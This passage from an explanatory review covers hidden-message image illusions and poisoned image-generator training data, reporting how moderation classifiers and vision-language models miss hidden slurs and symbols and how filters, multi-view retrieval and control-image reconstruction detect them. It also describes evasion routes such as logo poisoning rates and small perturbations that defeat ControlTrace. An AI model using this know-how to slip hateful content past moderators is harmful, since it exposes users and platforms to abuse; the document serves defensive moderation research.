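To reach the highest rates, the attacker must supply the whole collection. That is realistic for a small set in a particular style, but much less so for the billions of pictures used to train a general model. Lower rates can still be useful to an advertiser. At 10.5%, a user who makes 20 pictures has about an 89% chance of getting the logo at least once, if the pictures are independent. A narrower attack also requires altering fewer pictures. When the logo appeared only on backpacks, altering 5% of the training pictures put it into 48.5%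 of the test pictures.

Jang and colleagues warn that the same method could spread hate symbols, but they tested only logos, eight invented and six real. Someone looking through the data would probably notice a swastika more easily than an unfamiliar logo. The logos are also small objects in the scene, unlike the large patterns of light and dark in an illusion, so shrinking the picture would make the logos harder to find.

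Filters that check one training picture at a time are a weak defence, because each picture looks normal and fits its caption. The repetition of a logo across pictures reveals the attack. When Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o several pictures together and asked about the set, it could identify the recurring logo, and after detecting it in one picture, it kept detecting it in others. They give examples but no detection rate, and they consider the method too expensive for large collections.

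## Why automated moderators miss hidden patterns and what helps them

Hidden-pattern illusions are hard to moderate automatically because the scene that carries the hateful message looks harmless. Qu and colleagues tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models on the 1,571 illusions in which annotators had found a hateful message. No classifier flagged more than 20.9% of the hidden slurs or 24.5% of the hidden symbols, and no vision-language model flagged more than 10.2% of either.

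### Failing to see and failing to judge

A moderator may miss such a picture because it does not detect the message, or because it detects it but does not treat it as hateful. To distinguish these causes, Qu and colleagues also tested the 62 control images, which show the same messages openly. The table covers some of the moderators and gives the share of images each one flagged.

| Moderator | Slurs, open | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, open | Symbols, hidden |
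|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o flagged every message shown plainly, so it failed on the illusions because it didn't perceive the messages hidden in them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged few messages even when they were shown plainly, so its low score on the illusions is little evidence of whether it can detect a hidden pattern.

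Even the best scores may be too high, because this test had no harmless illusions to reveal false alarms. Q16 flagged 19% of the illusions whose message people had missed at first, and only slightly more of the obvious ones (23% to 26%). The scene itself, such as a ruined building, may have triggered some of its flags. The 10.2% came from LLaVA-Next, an open vision-language model, when the prompt told it to reason step by step. With simpler prompts, it had flagged only 8.7% of the same slurs shown openly. When Qu and colleagues asked it to name the hidden message, it correctly named 1.5% of the slurs and 0.2% of the symbols, so it probably gave most of its correct "yes" answers without reading the message.

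The other models did little better at naming messages. GPT-4o did best, naming 5.6% of the slurs and 6.5% of the symbols. Qu and colleagues also made 260 illusions that each hid a single digit, and no model named more than 9.5% of the digits, which a reluctance to repeat offensive words can't explain.

### Newer models

*SMSP*, published in March 2026, tested newer models on IlluChar, a set of about 3,600 illusions that hide digits, letters or Chinese characters. About 1,050 use realistic scenes made with ControlNet, and the rest use artificial textures such as stripes and dots. In the realistic scenes, GPT-5.2 read 3.3% of the characters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro read 5.2%. All three read at least 87% of the same kinds of character on a plain white background. Ten people read 99.0% of the hidden characters.

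The people had as much time as they wanted, and all of them squinted or moved away from the screen. When each picture appeared for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60%. So people don't see these patterns automatically either, but they can change how they look at a picture. Telling GPT-5.2 to imagine squinting raised its score only from 3.3% to 4.2%.

No published study seems to have tested the models released since then on hidden patterns. The nearest evidence is *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, such as counting objects or following a line. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% correctly in at least one of three tries. No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right. These scores understate the models' general ability because Su and colleagues removed questions that models found easy.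 They show that human and machine vision still differ, but they cannot be used to estimate how well models see illusions.

Some models can now edit an image before they answer, so in principle they could shrink a suspicious picture and look again. OpenAI's o4-mini has this ability in some settings, yet Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, found that it recognised none of 112 hidden words and objects. They do not state whether image editing was switched on. Studies of other visual tasks give little reason to expect that tools alone will solve the problem:

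- *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models and found that they often called an image tool without using what it returned, or planned the calls poorly.
- *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used photographs from which an essential part of an object had been removed. Models often reported the part as visible, and tools for cropping and adjusting contrast barely helped.
- Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave a model tools for drawing lines, cropping and comparing regions of classic optical illusions. It still tended to report an illusion where there was none.

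A model would have to suspect a hidden pattern, choose a suitable edit and then rely on the result. None of these three studies tested that sequence on hidden messages.

### Fine texture and coarse shapes

The *SMSP* researchers blame fine texture. They used a Fourier transform to measure how much fine detail a picture contains. If $F(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave that repeats $u$ times across the picture and $v$ times down it, the energy at frequency $r$ is

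$$E(r)=\sum_{r\le\sqrt{u^2+v^2}<r+1}|F(u,v)|^2 .$$

The illusions had far more energy at middle and high frequencies than plain pictures of the same characters. The hidden characters are mostly in the low frequencies.

The researchers then examined where attention falls in CLIP's image encoder, which many vision-language models use. They took the fifth of the picture with the highest attention scores and measured how much of it fell on the character. The share was nearly 100% in plain pictures but 59.6% in the illusions. Removing progressively more of the high frequencies raised it to 73.7%, and also shrinking the filtered picture raised it to 88.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same trend, and they also identified more of the characters as the texture disappeared.

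The filtering experiment is good evidence that texture makes the characters hard for models to read, since nothing else in the picture changed. It is weaker evidence that misplaced attention is the reason, because more than half of the strongest attention was already on the character before filtering, yet the models could read hardly any characters in realistic scenes. Filtering also makes the character stand out more from its surroundings, which would help almost any reader, whatever it attends to.

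Qu and colleagues found that CLIP groups hateful illusions by scene, regardless of the message, and places them closer to the description of the scene than to the hidden text. CLIP's training probably contributes to this. The captions in its training data usually describe the most obvious content of a picture, and the pictures date from before 2021, when illusions of this kind were rare.

Li and colleagues offer a related explanation. An image encoder divides a picture into patches and turns each into a token, and they think that many nearly identical tokens hide the pattern. A large illusion produced about 1,000 such tokens, compared with about 10 after shrinking. But a smaller picture has fewer tokens overall, so the number of repeated ones would fall even if repetition didn't hide the pattern.

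If the encoder loses the pattern, reasoning in words cannot recover it. *Position* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about visual tasks in general, and it fits the failure of prompts that ask a model to imagine squinting. Changing the picture before it reaches the encoder is more promising.

### Shrinking, filtering and stretching the contrast

The simplest way to help a model recognise a hidden pattern is to shrink the picture. Li and colleagues tested eleven models on HC-Bench, their set of 112 illusions. The models recognised between 0% and 5.4% of the hidden content when asked directly, and at most 10.7% when the question named the correct answer. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model recognised at least 91% of the words and at least 91% of the objects. Adjusting brightness and contrast without shrinking almost always failed,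 although the researchers tried this on only one picture.

The right amount of shrinking depends on the pattern. Too little leaves the texture in place, while too much merges the thin strokes of a Chinese character. The SMSP method therefore shows the model four versions of a picture: the original and three filtered copies. For a picture 1,000 pixels wide, the strongest filter keeps only waves that repeat up to 6 times across its width, and the other two keep waves that repeat up to about 12 and 25 times. The method then shrinks the copies to 10%, 20% and 40% of the original width and places each on a white background.

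The three copies suit characters of different sizes. Given the original and the most strongly filtered copy, Qwen3-VL-8B read 76% of the large characters and 47% of the small ones. Given the original and the most weakly filtered copy, it read 15% of the large characters and 88% of the small ones. Using all four versions raised its overall accuracy on IlluChar from 13.0% to 84.0% and the time per picture from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

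Qu and colleagues proposed blurring the picture and then applying histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness values evenly across the whole range. Suppose that, after blurring, the letters have values around 0.4, the background has values around 0.6, and the letters cover 30% of the picture. Equalisation replaces each value by its rank. The letters then occupy the range from 0 to 0.3, averaging 0.15, and the background occupies the rest, averaging 0.65, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.5. On the hateful illusions, the method raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 0.03 to 0.70 and Q16's from 0.21 to 0.82.

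The next table compares the two methods on IlluChar's realistic scenes, as reported in *SMSP*.

| Model | Unaltered picture | Blur and equalisation | SMSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8% | 39.6% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 27.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 22.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 8.2% | 41.9% |

SMSP had some advantage here, because the researchers had tuned its filters on characters of this kind. The two methods were closer on the hateful illusions, where Qwen3-VL-8B reached 71.0% with SMSP and 63.5% with blur and equalisation. With SMSP, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70.2%, but GPT-5.2 reached only 27.0%. GPT-5.2 had identified half of the harmless characters, so it may sometimes have recognised a hateful message but refused to name it.

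Replacing the original picture with a filtered version also makes a model worse at answering questions about ordinary photographs. On RealWorldQA, which tests this, blur and equalisation lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 70.0% to 45.5%. SMSP avoided this drop by including the original picture, and accuracy was 71.0%.

### What a high detection rate leaves out

All these results come from pictures with hidden content. *SMSP* usually told the model that a character was present and asked what it was. A platform would have to run the filter on millions of harmless pictures, including illusions, so it also needs to know how often the filter raises a false alarm.

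Balanced accuracy takes this into account by averaging the share of hateful pictures that a detector flags and the share of harmless ones that it passes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{hateful pictures flagged}}{\text{all hateful pictures}}+\frac{\text{harmless pictures passed}}{\text{all harmless pictures}}\right).$$

Suppose a filter flags 95 of 100 hateful illusions but also 75 of 100 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 95%, but its balanced accuracy is only (0.95 + 0.25) / 2 = 60%. A filter that flags every picture has a detection rate of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

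*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) applied this measure to a mixture of hateful illusions and illusions that hid a digit. Fixed filters that needed no training, such as blurring or contrast enhancement, reached at most about 60%. Some revealed more of the hateful messages but also caused more false alarms.

Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. The published error rates imply that the test had about 990 hateful pictures and 180 harmless ones. The filter in the example would have classified about 84% of them correctly, and so would a detector that flagged every picture.

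The 60% does not apply directly to GPT-4o with blur and equalisation, because Chen and Soydaner tested the filters with CLIP. GPT-4o might raise more or fewer false alarms. Qu and colleagues reported a detection rate of 0.70 for it but no false alarm rate for harmless pictures, so its balanced accuracy could be anywhere between 35% and 85%.

### Learning which view to trust

Chen and Soydaner's own method, Adaptive View Retrieval, reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. It starts by making seven views of a picture: the original, one with enhanced contrast, one that emphasises edges, three that separate foreground from background, and a strongly blurred one. It does the same with every template in a library of known messages. CLIP turns each view into a vector, and small trained networks adjust these vectors. Another small network looks at the picture and decides how much weight each view should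 have. The score for template $j$ is

$$S_j(x)=\tau\sum_{k=1}^{7}\alpha_k(x)\,\big\langle z_x^{(k)},z_j^{(k)}\big\rangle ,$$

where $\alpha_k(x)$ is the weight of view $k$ for picture $x$, the $z$ vectors represent the picture and the template in that view, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The template with the highest score is the match.

The weights given to different views of an image can change which template matches best. In an invented case with two views, a hidden symbol has a similarity of 0.8 to its own template in the blurred view and 0.4 in the foreground view. Its similarities to a digit's template are 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the digit's template scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. With weights of 0.7 for the blurred view and 0.3 for the foreground view, the symbol's template scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.62.

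In the experiments, the method relied mostly on the blurred view for slurs and weighted the views more evenly for clearly visible symbols. It gave the blurred view more weight when a message was faint. It flagged 95.9% of the hateful pictures and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones. Of its 58 errors, 17 were false alarms and 41 were missed hateful pictures, mostly ones with faint symbols.

Some of the gap between 60% and 93.2% comes from training rather than from choosing the right view, because Adaptive View Retrieval was trained and the fixed filters were not. Training on the original view alone gave 79.5%. Using all seven views with equal weights gave 89.1%, so the learned choice added about four points, though results varied by about three points between runs. The 79.5% result also helps explain why models fail. Chen and Soydaner left CLIP's encoder unchanged, so its encoding of the unaltered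 picture must still contain some trace of the hidden message, which ordinary moderators do not use.

The weak point of this test is its harmless pictures, which all hid digits. Real harmless illusions hide words, faces, brand names and much else, and most uploads hide nothing. A detector could do well on the test by learning to tell digits from everything else. Qu and colleagues used a wider range of harmless pictures when they trained CLIP itself to detect hateful illusions, adding hidden objects such as apples and chairs and the words for them. Their detector caught 94.7% of the hateful illusions, and its precision implies that it flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. However, they do not report keeping the test messages out of the training data, so the detector may have already seen most of them in other scenes.

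### Symbols missing from the library

Adaptive View Retrieval always returns the closest match in its library, so it misidentifies any symbol the library lacks. It can also misidentify symbols the library includes. In one of the misses that Chen and Soydaner show, it matched a faint hate symbol to a digit and passed the picture as harmless.

A separate part of the network classifies the picture as hateful or harmless, using the picture's combined views but not the matched template. A symbol that has no template could therefore still be flagged if it resembled the hateful examples from training. For the same reason, adding a template for that symbol lets the method identify it without retraining but does not change the classification. To address this, a platform could also flag every picture whose match is on its list of hate symbols.

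Chen and Soydaner put all pictures of each message in the same part of the data, so they tested on messages absent from training. But the 39 symbol images cover only 18 kinds of symbol, so a different drawing of the same kind could have been in the training set. They acknowledge that accuracy drops when whole families of symbols are new to the method, but don't say by how much. The drop matters because extremists can invent or adapt symbols faster than a moderator can collect them.

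Training a vision-language model on illusions has a similar limit. *SMSP* fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 illusions from IlluChar. The model then did better on other characters from IlluChar, but only about as well as before on illusions with other kinds of hidden pattern.

### Recovering the control image

A detector doesn't need a library if it can reconstruct the hidden picture itself. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) trained a small network to estimate the control image from a finished illusion. They used 9,600 pairs of illusions and control images, and penalised errors in brightness and edge position. A vision-language model then reads the reconstructed pattern, which no longer contains the scene. The extra step takes about 7 milliseconds per picture.

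FreqBlind is a test set of 6,000 illusions that hide object outlines or four-letter strings at three control strengths. Half of the strings are real words. The table gives the share of hidden patterns that Qwen2.5-VL-7B named correctly without being given a list of possible answers.

| Method | Outlines, all strengths | Outlines, weakest | Words, all strengths | Words, weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
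| Unaltered picture | 6.3% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Shrinking, as in *SemVink* | 19.4% | 2.8% | 53.6% | 9.1% |
| SMSP | 33.3% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 17.6% |
| Seven views, majority answer | 19.4% | 2.9% | 23.0% | 0.6% |
| ControlTrace | 60.2% | 45.4% | 61.6% | 28.3% |

The older remedies did much worse here than in their developers' tests. One reason is that HC-Bench accepted a general category, such as "face", as a correct answer for an object. Another is that Chen and Soydaner, who reported 98.2% on HC-Bench for a version of their method that asks a model about each of the seven views, counted a success if any of the seven answers was right. On FreqBlind's outlines, at least one answer was right in 45.1% of cases, but a real moderator would not know which answer to believe, and the majority answer was right in only 19.4%. Liu and colleagues also had to choose the settings for the seven views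 themselves, so the original version might do somewhat better.

The weakest illusions may matter less than the scores suggest, because a message that nobody can read does little harm. Li and colleagues, who used the same kind of ControlNet, found that people could not see the hidden content at control strengths below 1.2, and FreqBlind's weakest setting is 1.0. If the threshold is similar for both sets of images, the results at higher strengths are a better guide. There, SMSP scored 92.3% at reading strongly visible words, compared with 81.5% for ControlTrace.

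Real words were also easier to read than meaningless strings. When Liu and colleagues rearranged the letters of real words, ControlTrace's accuracy fell by 32 points and SMSP's by 23. The model apparently fills in unclear letters by matching them to a familiar word, which would help less with a coded slogan or a new slur.

They then measured false alarms, using a prompt that allowed the answer "none".

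| Pictures | SemVink | SMSP | Seven views | ControlTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hidden outlines, named correctly | 0.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary photographs, pattern reported | 10.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Generated scenes without a pattern, pattern reported | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Dense textures, pattern reported | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

With shrinking or SMSP, the model reported patterns in ordinary photographs more often than it found real ones in the weak illusions. ControlTrace did much better, but if 100 of a million uploads hid a weak outline, it would correctly name about 36 of them and falsely report patterns in nearly 53,000 ordinary photographs. Most of those false reports would presumably name harmless things, such as a cat, so a platform could discard them and send only suspected hate symbols to human reviewers. FreqBlind contains no hateful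 content, so the share of false reports that would reach the reviewers is unknown.

ControlTrace's accuracy also depends on how the illusion was made. JPEG compression and added noise lowered its accuracy on weak outlines by at most two points, but it performed badly on illusions made with some other ControlNets. With one of them, it named 4.8% of the outlines, while SMSP named 22.6%. An attacker who has the reconstruction network's weights can also compute faint changes to a picture that disrupt ControlTrace. Changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 reduced its accuracy on weak outlines from 43.3% to 9.0%. Liu and colleagues did not check whether people could still read the pattern afterwards, though changes that small would probably not hide it.
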